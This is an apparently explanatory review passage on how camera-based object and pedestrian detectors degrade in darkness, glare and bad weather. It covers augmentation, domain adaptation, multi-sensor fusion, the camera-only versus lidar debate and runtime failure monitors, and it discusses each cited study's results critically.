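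Task completion rates alone can be misleading. The simulated self-driving program finished some routes even when its camera picture was black. A robot arm that has learned where the cup usually stands might likewise pick it up without using the picture, so a high success rate would not show whether the arm would stop for a hand.

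## Does training on degraded images make a detector robust?

The saw's hand detector probably missed gloved hands because its training pictures contained too few of them, so the obvious remedy is to add more. Similarly, training a detector on noisy, blurred and dark images should reduce the part of the performance loss that comes from domain shift, because the degraded images it meets in use would be more like those it was trained on.

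### Adding the damage during training

The simplest method is augmentation, which changes the training images at random. Each time the training program loads an image, it picks a type of change and its strength. It may add a random error to every pixel, average neighbouring pixels to blur the image, or halve every pixel value to darken it. The detector trains on the altered image with the original bounding boxes. This should make it rely more on features that survive the damage, such as the outline of a body, than on fine texture.

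Random erasing covers part of a training image with a plain or noisy rectangle, so that the detector can't depend on one part of a pedestrian's body. As the results from KITTI and Lagos showed, covering parts of pedestrians can help on one dataset and hurt on another.

Pais and colleagues simulated dark scenes for their tests by removing electrons from RAW images. Training images made the same way would be more realistic than finished pictures that have been darkened.

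A detector may score well after augmentation only because it has learned the particular damage used in the test. Niżeniec and colleagues, for example, augmented their validation images as well as their training images. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) avoids this problem by basing its conclusions about robustness on an anomaly detector trained without the augmentations that resembled the test's changes in zoom and brightness. Another version, trained with every augmentation, scored higher on clean images.

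In *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026), adding random blur and noise to the training images improved all three detectors tested on drone images of vehicles. With this training, the simplest detector had an mAP of 79.5 on clean images and kept 92% of that score on degraded ones. A redesigned detector with the same training kept 97% of its own clean-image score, so the redesign added robustness that augmentation alone had not provided. The test degradations were also synthetic, so some of the robustness may come from the detectors having trained on similar ones.

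### How much damage until the first failure?

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, measured robustness by making a condition worse until the detector failed. For an image x, the first failure coefficient is

FFC(x) = min { i : M(x) ≁ M(φ(x, i)) }

M is the detector, and φ(x, i) is the image x with a degradation such as fog added at strength i, from 0 to 1. The sign ≁ means that the two outputs differ because the class changed or the boxes overlap too little. The average first failure coefficient (AFFC) is the mean of the first failure coefficient over all test images.

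Suppose a detector first fails at a fog strength of 0.40 on one image and 0.65 on a second, and does not fail on a third even at full strength, which counts as 1. The AFFC is (0.40 + 0.65 + 1) / 3, or about 0.68. Pettersen and Zhu raised the strength in steps of 0.025 instead of using a faster search, because a detector that fails at one strength may work again at a higher one.

Researchers tested four detectors, including one from the Detectron2 software library, on 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO. They used software to simulate seven conditions.

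| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Rain | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Snow | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Shadow | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sun flare | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Brightening | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Darkening | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

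Faster R-CNN was clearly the most robust by this measure, and the newer YOLO hardly improved on the older one. The high scores for darkening don't mean that these detectors work well at night. Pettersen and Zhu counted only the best-recognised object in each image, which is often large and clear, and darkening in software adds no sensor noise. They also compared each detector with its own output on the clean image, so a pedestrian it missed there can't lower its score.

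The average is not a safe limit either. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that Faster R-CNN becomes unreliable above a fog strength of 0.70, but the standard deviation was 0.18. If the strengths at which images fail follow a bell curve, half the images fail before 0.70 and about one in six before 0.52. The strengths also have no fixed relation to measures of real weather, such as visibility in metres. In the snow test, confidence dropped sharply at the first step and then partly recovered, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to the simulation.

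The second experiment tested whether training on synthetic bad weather raises the coefficient. A university racing team had built a YOLOv5s detector for the cones that mark a track, then retrained it in three stages. The first stage added synthetic images of all seven conditions and more orange cones, the second added orange cones in synthetic bad weather, and the third added natural images taken in adverse conditions.

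On 100 real track images with simulated conditions, the first stage raised the average AFFC from 83.9% to 89.6%. The next two stages lowered it slightly, but it stayed above 83.9%. Most of the improvement came from sun flare, where the first stage raised the AFFC from 65% to 92.5%, and from brightening, where it rose from 86.7% to 100%. In rain and darkness, the AFFC rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points. In snow, even the best retrained version scored 69.7%, below the 72.4% scored before retraining.

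Pettersen and Zhu describe this as diminishing returns and possibly catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. The diminishing returns are plausible, but small differences on 100 images are weak evidence of forgetting. The test also used the same seven types of condition as the training, so the gain from 83.9% to 89.6% doesn't show that the detector would work well in conditions it wasn't trained on.

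### Testing a condition absent from training

*PhysAug* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides a stricter test. It trained detectors only on clear daytime street scenes, then tested them on images that included real night images and scenes with rain or fog.

OA-Mix, one of the methods Xu and colleagues compared, mixes augmented copies of an image. Such methods typically pass the image through several random chains of changes, blend the results with random weights, and mix in some of the original, so the detector trains on many combinations instead of a few fixed corruptions. OA-Mix also treats objects and background separately. DivAlign uses varied augmentations too, and adds a training penalty that encourages consistent results across them. Xu and colleagues' own method, PhysAug, applies a random filter to imitate uneven light and adds random wave patterns to imitate particles in the air.

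| Training method | Clear day | Clear night | Rainy night | Fog by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.4 | 37.5 | 14.6 | 33.1 |
| OA-Mix | 56.4 | 38.6 | 14.8 | 38.1 |
| DivAlign | 52.8 | 42.5 | 24.1 | 37.2 |
| PhysAug | 60.2 | 44.9 | 23.1 | 40.8 |

All three methods raised mAP on clean daytime images. OA-Mix gained 6 points by day but only about 1 on clear nights. PhysAug scored highest on clear nights, but it kept 75% of its daytime score there, almost the same as the baseline's 74%, so it made the detector better in general rather than less sensitive to darkness. DivAlign kept 80%. On rainy nights, PhysAug improved robustness, keeping 38% of its daytime score compared with the baseline's 29%.

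### Turning day into night

Labelled night images are scarce, but an image generator can turn labelled daytime images into night scenes, and the original bounding boxes can be reused. However, the generator may distort, move or erase a distant pedestrian. If it erases the pedestrian and the box remains, the detector learns to report people who aren't there.

George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, trained a generator to translate images into night scenes. A second network pushes the generator's output to resemble real night images. A large pretrained vision model compares patches of the original and translated images, and the training penalises changes in their content. A pedestrian detector also checks the translated image, and the training adds a penalty if a person is missing or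 distorted.

The researchers tested the translated images with two detectors on EuroCity Persons, a large set of European street scenes. Training on these images lowered the log-average miss rate at night from 20% to 16% for Pedestron and from 19% to 18% for a YOLO model. Training on the full set of real night images gave 14% and 16%, so the translated images achieved two thirds of the gain from real images for Pedestron and one third for YOLO. Pedestron also reached 14% when the researchers added real night images equal to a fifth of the translated set.

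Synthetic night images can also fail to improve a detector. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), adding them worsened a detector trained only on synthetic data and left another's average performance unchanged. However, in one real night picture, all the detectors trained with synthetic data found the runway, while a detector trained on real images without night scenes missed it.

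### Learning from unlabelled night images

Another option is to collect real night images and let a detector label them. In the usual method, called mean teacher, a "student" detector first trains on labelled daytime images, and a copy of it becomes the "teacher". The teacher looks at a lightly altered night image and proposes boxes, and the program keeps those with a confidence above, say, 0.8. The student then trains on a heavily altered version of the same image, with these boxes as the correct answers. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

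θ_teacher ← α · θ_teacher + (1 − α) · θ_student

With α = 0.999, each step replaces 0.1% of the teacher's weights, so the teacher averages roughly the last thousand versions of the student.

This only works if the first teacher can already find some objects at night. If it misses a pedestrian, the student learns to treat that person as background. Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025), in *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, therefore built a separate teacher from DINOv2, a vision model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. They kept its weights fixed and trained only a detection head on Cityscapes. The table shows results on the night images of ACDC. The small detectors all have the same design.

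| Detector and training | mAP at night |
|---|---|
| Small, labelled Cityscapes images only | 19.7 |
| Small, 400 labelled night images only | 24.6 |
| Small, Cityscapes and an ordinary teacher | 29.5 |
| Small, Cityscapes and the DINOv2 teacher | 36.4 |
| Small, Cityscapes and 400 labelled night images | 37.2 |
| Large DINOv2 detector, labelled Cityscapes images only | 39.4 |

With the DINOv2 teacher, the small detector performed almost as well as it did with correct night labels. For pedestrians alone, the gain over the ordinary teacher was smaller, from about 36 to 40 AP. With only 106 test images, differences of two or three points mean little.

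In an experiment on a different dataset, Lavoie and colleagues also found that the detector got steadily worse after they switched from the DINOv2 labels to the teacher's own labels partway through training. They suspect that the teacher confuses rare classes, such as buses and trucks, and that the student then reinforces the errors.

### Adapting while the camera is running

Test-time adaptation changes a detector during use, without any labels. The kind that needs the least computation adjusts normalisation, the step in which a network rescales its features using averages from the training images. It recalculates those averages from the incoming images. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* that Faster R-CNN's AP on Pascal-C was 30.5 without adaptation. It fell to 15.0 with recalculated averages and rose to 45.2 with a method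 that trains on the boxes the detector predicts with high confidence.

The detectors in those tests adapted to one corruption at a time, but a car may drive from rain into a tunnel and out into low sun. *Continual Adaptation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptation to the 15 corruptions of COCO-C in sequence. Ordinary mean-teacher training lowered the average mAP of Faster R-CNN from 15.5 to 14.5. The paper's method updates only small added modules and keeps the features of each class close to those from the original training. It raised the average to 21.6 but lowered mAP on clean images from 44.2 to 42.4.

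The benefit was much less clear on real images. On clear nights, the adapted detector scored 35.3 and the unadapted one 35.5. The large gains, of 5 to 6 points, were on dusk and night scenes with computer-generated rain.

*TTA-DAME* (2025) uses a classifier to identify night images and send them to a separate night detector, so the adapting detector handles only daytime weather. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review, describes test-time adaptation as barely explored for detectors and lists forgetting, memory and delay among the open problems. A detector that changes on the road is also harder to approve, because the version in use is no longer the one engineers tested.

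### Do larger models and more real data make special methods unnecessary?

There is good evidence that detectors pretrained on large, varied image collections are often robust to degraded images. The large DINOv2 detector was trained without labelled night images, yet it scored higher on ACDC at night than every small detector, including the one trained with correct night labels. Its pretraining images may well have included night scenes, which is the advantage of varied data. Grounding DINO scored 44.8 on Pascal-C without any adaptation, almost the same as the best adapted Faster R-CNN. In *DINOv3* (2025), the successor to DINOv2, a small detection head on a fixed backbone achieved the best results on COCO and a clear lead on COCO-O. However, COCO-O includes paintings and cartoons as well as bad weather, so that lead is weak evidence of robustness to sensor noise.

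Training on real labels also works better than adaptation when there are enough of them. Lavoie and colleagues' small detector scored 47.8 on daytime images from BDD100K after adapting from Cityscapes, but 54.4 when it trained on about 37,000 labelled BDD100K images. On ACDC night images, adaptation scored 12 points higher than training on only 400 labelled images.

Special methods still helped the large models. Gao and colleagues raised Grounding DINO's score on Pascal-C from 44.8 to 56.2 by adjusting a few extra inputs, called prompts, while leaving the original weights fixed. The gain was only 1.4 points on 13 other datasets, which mostly contain different subjects rather than added corruptions. A car or robot may also lack the computing power to run a billion-parameter model on every frame.

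The evidence favours collecting real images of common conditions, such as lit streets at night, and using large models to label them for training smaller ones. Training on synthetic images and adaptation are more useful for conditions that are rare or dangerous to photograph.

### Why training can't restore a missing signal

Suppose a distant pedestrian on an unlit road covers 20 pixels. The sensor collects an average of 1 electron per pixel from the background and 0.9 from the pedestrian's coat, so those pixels total about 20 electrons when the pedestrian is absent and 18 when present. Shot noise alone gives that total a standard deviation of more than 4 electrons. If a pedestrian is there half the time, even a perfect detector that knew exactly where to look would be right only about 59% of the time. A read noise of 3 electrons per pixel lowers that to 53%, close to chance. With the same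 read noise, the detector would be right about 76% of the time for a nearby pedestrian who covers 2,000 pixels.

Training on degraded images can help a detector make better use of the information in an image, but it cannot recover information the camera did not capture. Where headlights saturate the pixels or a van blocks the view, the image may be identical with and without a pedestrian, and the detector must then give the same output in both cases.

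Training on extremely dark images may do harm. Software that darkens a daytime picture keeps every labelled box, including those around people who are no longer visible. Training then penalises the detector for missing these people, and the detector can reduce that penalty only by guessing from the surroundings, such as by reporting people wherever there is a pavement. This would raise its recall but also its false alarms.

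## Do radar, lidar, thermal and event cameras make up for what a camera loses?

When a camera records too little light, another sensor may still record a usable signal. On the test track, darkness sharply reduced a camera's detection rate but had no significant effect on a radar. But the other sensors have their own weaknesses, and a poorly designed system that combines them with a camera can perform worse than one without the camera.

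### How the other sensors work

Lidar sends out short laser pulses and times the echoes. An echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from 30 metres away. Many thousands of echoes form a point cloud, a three-dimensional outline of the surfaces around the car. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in complete darkness. But the pulses spread apart as they travel, so a distant pedestrian reflects only a few of them, and fog or snow scatters many before they arrive.

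Radar does the same with radio waves. At 77 GHz the waves are about 4 millimetres long, far longer than a fog droplet is wide, so they pass through fog almost undisturbed. Movement towards or away from the radar shifts the echo's frequency, so the radar can measure that speed directly. The picture is coarse, though. An antenna 10 centimetres wide can separate two objects only if they are about 2 degrees apart, which is nearly 2 metres at 50 metres. A pedestrian next to a parked car can disappear in the car's much stronger echo.

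A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm. A person stands out on a cold night but less so on a hot evening when the road and walls are about as warm as the person's clothes. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation, so the camera can't sit behind a windscreen.

A gated camera fires a flash of near-infrared light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen range of distances returns. To view the zone from 50 to 80 metres, it opens the shutter 333 nanoseconds after the flash and closes it at 533 nanoseconds. Light scattered back by fog in the first 50 metres arrives before the shutter opens, so it doesn't appear in the image.

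An event camera records changes in brightness rather than ordinary pictures. Each pixel reports independently, within microseconds, when the logarithm of its brightness has changed by more than a threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, the average in Feng and Zhou's simulations, brightness has to rise by about 28% to trigger an event, whether the scene is bright or dark. A coat 10% darker than the wall behind it would trigger no event. If neither the camera nor anything in the scene moves, the output is only noise, as *Analytical Review of Event-Based Camera Depth Estimation Methods and Systems* explains.

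| Sensor | Darkness | Low sun or headlights | Fog, rain and snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | No loss | No loss | Little loss in fog, more in heavy rain or snow |
| Lidar | No loss | Some loss of range in strong sun | Fewer echoes from objects, false ones from droplets |
| Thermal camera | No loss | Little loss, but sun-warmed surfaces reduce contrast | Some loss, severe in dense fog |
| Gated camera | Little loss within reach of its flash | Sunlight competes with the flash | Less loss than an ordinary camera |
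| Event camera | Fewer real events, so noise matters more | Little loss, but flickering lamps cause false events | Loses contrast, like an ordinary camera |

A van blocks all five, apart from occasional radar echoes that travel underneath it.

### Where to combine the data

In early fusion, software combines the sensors' data before a neural network analyses them. It might attach the distance of each lidar point to the pixel in the same direction, so that the network receives red, green, blue and distance values. This keeps the most detail but requires exact alignment. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and turns half a degree relative to the lidar, every distance is attached about 9 pixels from the correct position.

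Feature-level fusion processes each sensor's data in a separate network, then merges the resulting features. Most recent systems merge them on a bird's-eye view, a grid of the ground seen from above. Lidar points already have a position on that grid, but the network has to estimate how far away each camera feature is. With the same focal length, a feature 200 pixels to the right of the image centre lies 6 metres to the right at a depth of 30 metres. If the network estimates 36 metres instead, it places the feature 1.2 metres too far to the right and 6 metres too far ahead.

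With late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and the software merges their boxes. Feng and Zhou, for example, kept the boxes from both of their detectors and removed duplicates with non-maximum suppression. A developer can add late fusion to an existing system without retraining it, but weak evidence can be lost before the merge. If the camera and the radar each pick up a faint sign of a pedestrian, both detectors may stay below their thresholds, even though the two signs together would have been convincing.

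### How often do both sensors miss?

Suppose a camera misses 20% of pedestrians, a radar misses 10%, and the misses are independent. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian would miss only 2% of them (0.2 × 0.1), but it would also brake for the false alarms of both sensors. A car that brakes only when both sensors detect a pedestrian would have fewer false alarms, but it would miss 28% of pedestrians, more than with the camera alone.

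The chance that both sensors miss the same person rises above 2% when the same conditions impair both. In a hypothetical example, one case in ten happens in heavy snow, where the camera misses 65% and the radar 55%, while in all other cases they miss 15% and 5%. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 10%, but both miss in about 4.3% of cases, more than twice as many as before, and most of these joint misses happen in the snow. The joint rate could reach at most 10%, if the camera missed everyone the radar misses.

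In Feng and Zhou's driving data, which included 37,790 objects in low light, the detector that used an event camera missed 27% of these objects and the one that used an ordinary camera missed 43%. If the misses were independent, about 11% of the objects would have gone undetected by both. The actual share was 25%, and the ordinary-camera detector missed 95% of the objects that the event-camera detector missed. Object size is the most likely shared cause, since it affected detection far more than brightness or speed did. Two sensors looking from the same place both receive little information about a small, distant object.

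### What extra sensors add at night

*SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2025) tested several sensor combinations on recordings from northern Europe. The table shows AP for pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away, the hardest group, with a lenient IoU threshold of 0.1.

| Sensors | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera, lidar | 28.6 | 20.8 |
| Gated camera, lidar | 26.9 | 22.1 |
| Both cameras, lidar | 28.9 | 22.3 |
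| Ordinary camera, lidar, radar | 35.0 | 21.0 |
| Gated camera, lidar, radar | 32.2 | 24.4 |
| Both cameras, lidar, radar | 35.6 | 26.9 |

Using all four sensors raised AP at night by about 6 points, or 29%, but the system still did worse at night than the ordinary camera and lidar did by day. Some of that gap probably comes from differences between the day and night scenes, because a separate detector that used only lidar, which needs no daylight, also fell from 19.3 by day to 14.6 at night.

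Adding radar to the ordinary camera and lidar raised the score by more than 6 points by day but by almost nothing at night, even though radar doesn't depend on light. The network refines the radar's features with information from the ordinary camera, so a dark picture may have weakened the radar's contribution too.

In fog, the four-sensor system scored 34.3 for pedestrians at the same distance. The best of four earlier systems with only a camera and lidar scored 17.1. The difference reflects both the extra sensors and a new network.

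### When the camera makes the result worse

A network that has learned to rely on a camera may keep relying on it when the picture is useless. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, measured this by adding a camera to two existing lidar-radar detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF, and sorting the test recordings by how much snow, rain or fog obscured the picture. They scored the detectors by average precision (AP) for cars in the bird's-eye view.

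| Detector and camera picture | Lidar and radar | Camera added | Camera added, with reliability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, clear | 77.0 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| L4DR, partly obscured | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.1 |
| L4DR, fully obscured | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, clear | 68.8 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| 3D-LRF, partly obscured | 73.0 | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| 3D-LRF, fully obscured | 38.8 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

When the picture was fully obscured, adding the camera lowered 3D-LRF's score by a third. The table also shows that lidar and radar alone scored much lower in the recordings where the camera was useless, because the severe weather that obscured the camera also weakened their echoes.

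The remedy in the last column is a small network that estimates a reliability R between 0 and 1 for each part of the picture. It multiplies the camera's features F by a weight:

F′ = F · (α + (1 − α) · R)

With α = 0.2, a fully reliable region keeps its full strength and a fully unreliable one keeps 20%. No one had labelled reliability region by region, so Park and colleagues labelled whole pictures as clear, partly obscured or fully obscured. During training, the program compares the camera's features with the lidar and radar features for the same place. It learns to make them similar in clear pictures and different in fully obscured ones, then uses how closely they match as a target for R.

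Without this extra guidance, when the network learned its weights only from detection errors, L4DR's overall AP fell from 78.6 to 76.4. The full method reached 82.0, but it is slow. On a desktop graphics card, L4DR with the weighted camera produced 4.2 results a second, so a car at 50 km/h would travel 3.3 metres between results.

Late fusion can fail in a similar way. Feng and Zhou found that the event-camera detector was overconfident, and its wrong boxes could displace correct ones from the ordinary camera. When they kept boxes of any confidence, AP for small objects fell from 8.6 with the ordinary camera alone to 5.2 after fusion.

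A sensor that stops completely is easier to prepare for, because developers can switch sensors off at random during training. *MambaFusion* (2026) did this and kept 85% of its mAP without the cameras and 67% without the lidar. *BEVFusion*, an older, widely used design, also depends more on lidar than on cameras. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), clean lidar data largely compensated for a blocked camera, but detection dropped significantly without lidar. These systems locate objects in three dimensions, which favours a sensor that measures distance, so the results don't show that lidar matters more for recognising what an object is.

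Other researchers try to make fusion more flexible. *SARFusion* (2026) chooses for each candidate object whether to use the camera, the lidar or both. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that repairs the merged features of an existing detector. The added network improved mAP by 4.4% in low light, but by only 1.2% when cameras dropped out.

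### Pairing an event camera with an ordinary one

Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras*, argued for pairing a standard camera with an event camera because of the speed this offers. Car cameras typically take 30 to 45 pictures a second and record nothing for the 22 to 33 milliseconds in between, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 31 to 46 centimetres. In their system, one network analyses each picture and passes its features to a second network, which updates the bounding boxes as new events arrive. The pictures supply detail that events lack, especially when little is moving.

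With pictures alone, mAP fell by 10.8 points within 50 milliseconds if the software assumed that objects stayed where they were, and by 6.4 if it extrapolated their movement. It didn't fall when the software also used events. Together, an event camera and a camera taking 20 pictures a second reacted as fast as a camera taking 5,000 pictures a second, with the data rate of a camera taking 45. But this comparison left out objects that appeared or disappeared between pictures, so it shows that the system follows known objects well but doesn't show how much earlier it would detect a child running out from behind a van.

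In 2026, Feng and Zhou tested an event camera paired with an ordinary camera in different kinds of light. Their study is about construction sites, but its main results come from a car driving on public roads. The cameras shared a half-silvered mirror, so they recorded the same view. In low light, the best event-camera detector had an AP of 27.2, compared with 21.3 for the ordinary camera, and combining their boxes raised it only to 27.8. The combination gained more in well-lit scenes, where it reached 44.7, compared with 42.0 and 39.7 for the two cameras separately.

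In low light, the event-camera detector found 69% of people and the ordinary-camera detector found 38%. The gap was smaller for all objects together (73% and 57%). Among people who appeared small in the image, the detectors found 30% and 3%. The labels may favour the event camera, because in poor light annotators drew the boxes on images reconstructed from events. A person who triggered no events would probably have no box, so failing to detect them would not count as a miss.

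To find out why an event-camera detector fails in the dark, Feng and Zhou deleted events from six of the brighter driving recordings and added random ones.

| Input | AP | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 42.7 | – |
| 30% of events | 29.9 | 12.8 |
| All events, light noise | 38.4 | 4.3 |
| 30% of events, light noise | 13.9 | 28.8 |

If the two kinds of damage added up, the last loss would be 17.1 points. It is much larger because the deletion lowers the ratio of real events to false ones. Light noise adds about 10 false events for every 100 real ones. After the deletion, only 30 real events remain for the same 10 false ones, so the ratio drops from 10:1 to 3:1. The detector could tolerate this noise in a strong signal, but now the noise obscures the outlines of objects.

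Feng and Zhou therefore attribute the failure to the signal-to-noise ratio, not brightness itself. Two other results support this. Brightness had only a small effect on whether the event-camera detector found an object of a given size and speed. When they simulated a scene with about 1/64 to 1/128 of the light, the detector kept 77 to 80% of its AP if it lost only events, but 33 to 49% if the noise also stayed at its daytime level. Darkness still harms detection because it reduces the number of real events. A filter that removed isolated events recovered more than half of the loss from stronger noise when all real events were present, but it helped little when 70% of them were missing. More light or less sensor noise would address the cause directly.

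The noise in this experiment was uniform and artificial, whereas noise from lamps and faulty pixels forms patterns. The construction sites were also computer-generated and contained no people. In a sandy yard at night, dimming the floodlights to a tenth of their brightness reduced the ordinary camera's AP from 11.1 to 0.3 and the event camera's from 6.8 to 4.9. Both detectors had been trained on road traffic, which explains the low scores. The result supports adding event cameras to a dark site, but it gives little indication of how many workers they would detect there.

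### Are cameras enough for a driverless car?

Tesla relies on cameras for automated driving, while Waymo's driverless cars combine cameras, lidar and radar. In 2021, Tesla announced that it would remove radar from the Model 3 and Model Y cars it built in the United States. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* calls the decision controversial because it leaves no second type of sensor.

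Supporters of relying on cameras point out that people drive with their eyes. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in January 2026 that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem" and that cameras already provide enough information, according to New India Abroad. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, partly agrees. In a talk quoted by CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he called cameras alone "a very reasonable way to go" for matching human drivers or assisting them. But he argued that with weak sensors, safety stops improving too early for a car meant to be far safer than a human driver.

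Elluswamy's claim is plausible in good light, where many misses happen because the software misinterprets a picture that shows the pedestrian clearly. It can't be true on every dark road, because software can't recover light that the camera didn't collect. Tesla's driverless taxi service in Austin shows the difficulty. On 2 October 2026, Tesla announced that the service would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

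Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, argues that lidar is the answer because it measures shape and needs no contrast. This is true in principle, but a kitten is a hard target for lidar too. Pulses 0.1 degrees apart land 7 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so a kitten 20 centimetres long and 15 high would reflect about six of them. Limiting a service to the hours when its cameras work is also a legitimate safety measure, whatever sensors the car has.

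Musk's second argument is that lidar and radar reduce safety because they can conflict with cameras. In August 2025 he wrote, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" According to Teslarati, he added that Tesla's safety had improved once it concentrated on cameras. Conflicts are a real problem, because a car that brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle will brake for every false alarm, and one that brakes only when the sensors agree will miss more people. Park and colleagues' results show that a bad signal can undermine a good one. In their tests, though, the bad signal came from the camera, and weighting it by reliability removed nearly all of the harm. Using only cameras avoids the conflict, but leaves no other type of sensor to detect a pedestrian the cameras miss.

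Cost is the third argument. Musk called lidar "expensive and unnecessary" in 2019. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes that a full-scale robotaxi business would need millions of vehicles in the United States alone, so the price of each one affects how fast the service can grow. The argument has weakened as prices have fallen. Uber's chief executive, whose post Musk was answering in 2025, put the price of a solid-state lidar (one with no spinning parts) at $500. The full added cost per car is higher, because each car needs several sensors and more computing power to process their data.

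Waymo argues that using several kinds of sensor provides redundancy. Dolgov says that the company processes each sensor's data separately before combining them, and that during a dust storm in Phoenix the lidar identified a pedestrian who was barely visible in the camera images. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026) reports that Waymo has driven 220 million miles without a human driver and Tesla 380,000. The mileage shows that cars with cameras, lidar and radar can operate on a large scale, but not how much of their safety comes from lidar and radar, since the companies' software and operating areas also differ. A direct test would compare the same car with and without the extra sensors.

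How much a second sensor helps depends on how often the same conditions make both sensors fail. If a camera and a second sensor each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in one case in a million. If the second sensor also misses a tenth of the pedestrians the camera misses, that rises to one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many.

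## Can a system tell when its cameras no longer see well enough?

In Park and colleagues' tests, sensor fusion worked better once the network could estimate how reliable each part of the camera image was. A car or robot can also use this estimate to decide when to slow down, stop or call for help. Software that checks a detector during use is called a runtime monitor. One kind, degradation detection, checks for poor visibility, such as glare or fog, and then warns the driver or changes how the system behaves.

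### Why confidence scores don't settle it

When a detector misses a pedestrian, it outputs no box and therefore no confidence score. The network does score thousands of candidate positions before a threshold removes the low ones, but a low score beside the road can mean either that the pavement is empty or that a pedestrian there is too dark to recognise.

The scores of the remaining boxes don't help much either. In Lu's test with Gaussian noise, most detections disappeared but the remaining boxes were mostly correct, so a monitor that checked only those boxes would have found little wrong.

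Confidence can also be high when the detector is wrong. Ideally, nine out of ten boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct, but developers can confirm this only for images like the ones they tested. In a very different image, a streak of sunlight on a wet road might score 0.9 as a car.

### What a monitor can measure

The simplest monitors measure image quality, such as the share of saturated pixels, the contrast or the sharpness of edges. They can detect a covered lens or a picture washed out by the sun, but an average over the whole picture can miss a problem in a small, important area. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high covers 36 × 30 pixels at 50 metres, or about 0.05% of a 1,920 × 1,080 picture. Glare that hides only this car therefore hardly changes the average. A dark picture also does not necessarily mean that the camera is faulty, because an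 unlit road looks dark even when the camera works perfectly.

Other monitors estimate the detector's uncertainty. One method runs several separately trained detectors on the same picture and measures how much their boxes differ. Large differences suggest that the evidence in the picture is weak. But detectors trained on the same images may all miss the same pedestrian, and the monitor would then measure no difference. Running five detectors also takes about five times as much computation as running one.

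A monitor can instead test whether a picture is unfamiliar. In one version that Zimmermann and colleagues tried, the software stores the detector's features for the training images, then measures the distance from a new picture's features to the fifth-nearest stored example. A large distance triggers a warning. This test can mislead, because a detector may find everyone in a street with unusual buildings yet miss a half-hidden person in a street like thousands it trained on.

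Cars with several kinds of sensor can also compare their readings. If the radar reports an object 40 metres ahead and the camera doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. A car with only cameras can compare successive pictures, because a vehicle that the tracker has followed for five seconds shouldn't vanish from the middle of the lane. These comparisons fail when nothing has detected the object, as often happened in Feng and Zhou's low-light recordings.

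The most direct method is to predict when the detector will miss someone. A developer runs the detector on labelled images, marks those in which it missed a person, and trains a second network to recognise such images.

### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor, Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), works this way. It compares two numerical descriptions of the same picture. One is the internal features of the detector, YOLOv8l, at three scales, and the other is a list of 768 numbers describing the whole picture, produced by DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. A small network combines the detector's features with information from DINO, then converts each description into a list of 64 numbers. Training changes only this network, not the detector or DINO.

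The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

s = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

Here e₁ is a list of 64 numbers from the detector, and e₂ is a list of 64 numbers from DINO. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the lists had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (5, 0) would score 0.6. KGFP's threshold is 0.843, an angle of about 32 degrees, so it would accept a picture that scored 0.96 and give a warning for one that scored 0.6.

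The researchers trained the network on about 58,000 COCO photographs containing people. They labelled a picture unsafe if YOLOv8l missed even one person at a confidence threshold of 0.5. The network learned to make the two lists of numbers point in similar directions for safe pictures and in different directions for unsafe ones. Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the researchers expected a very unfamiliar picture to cause a warning by default.

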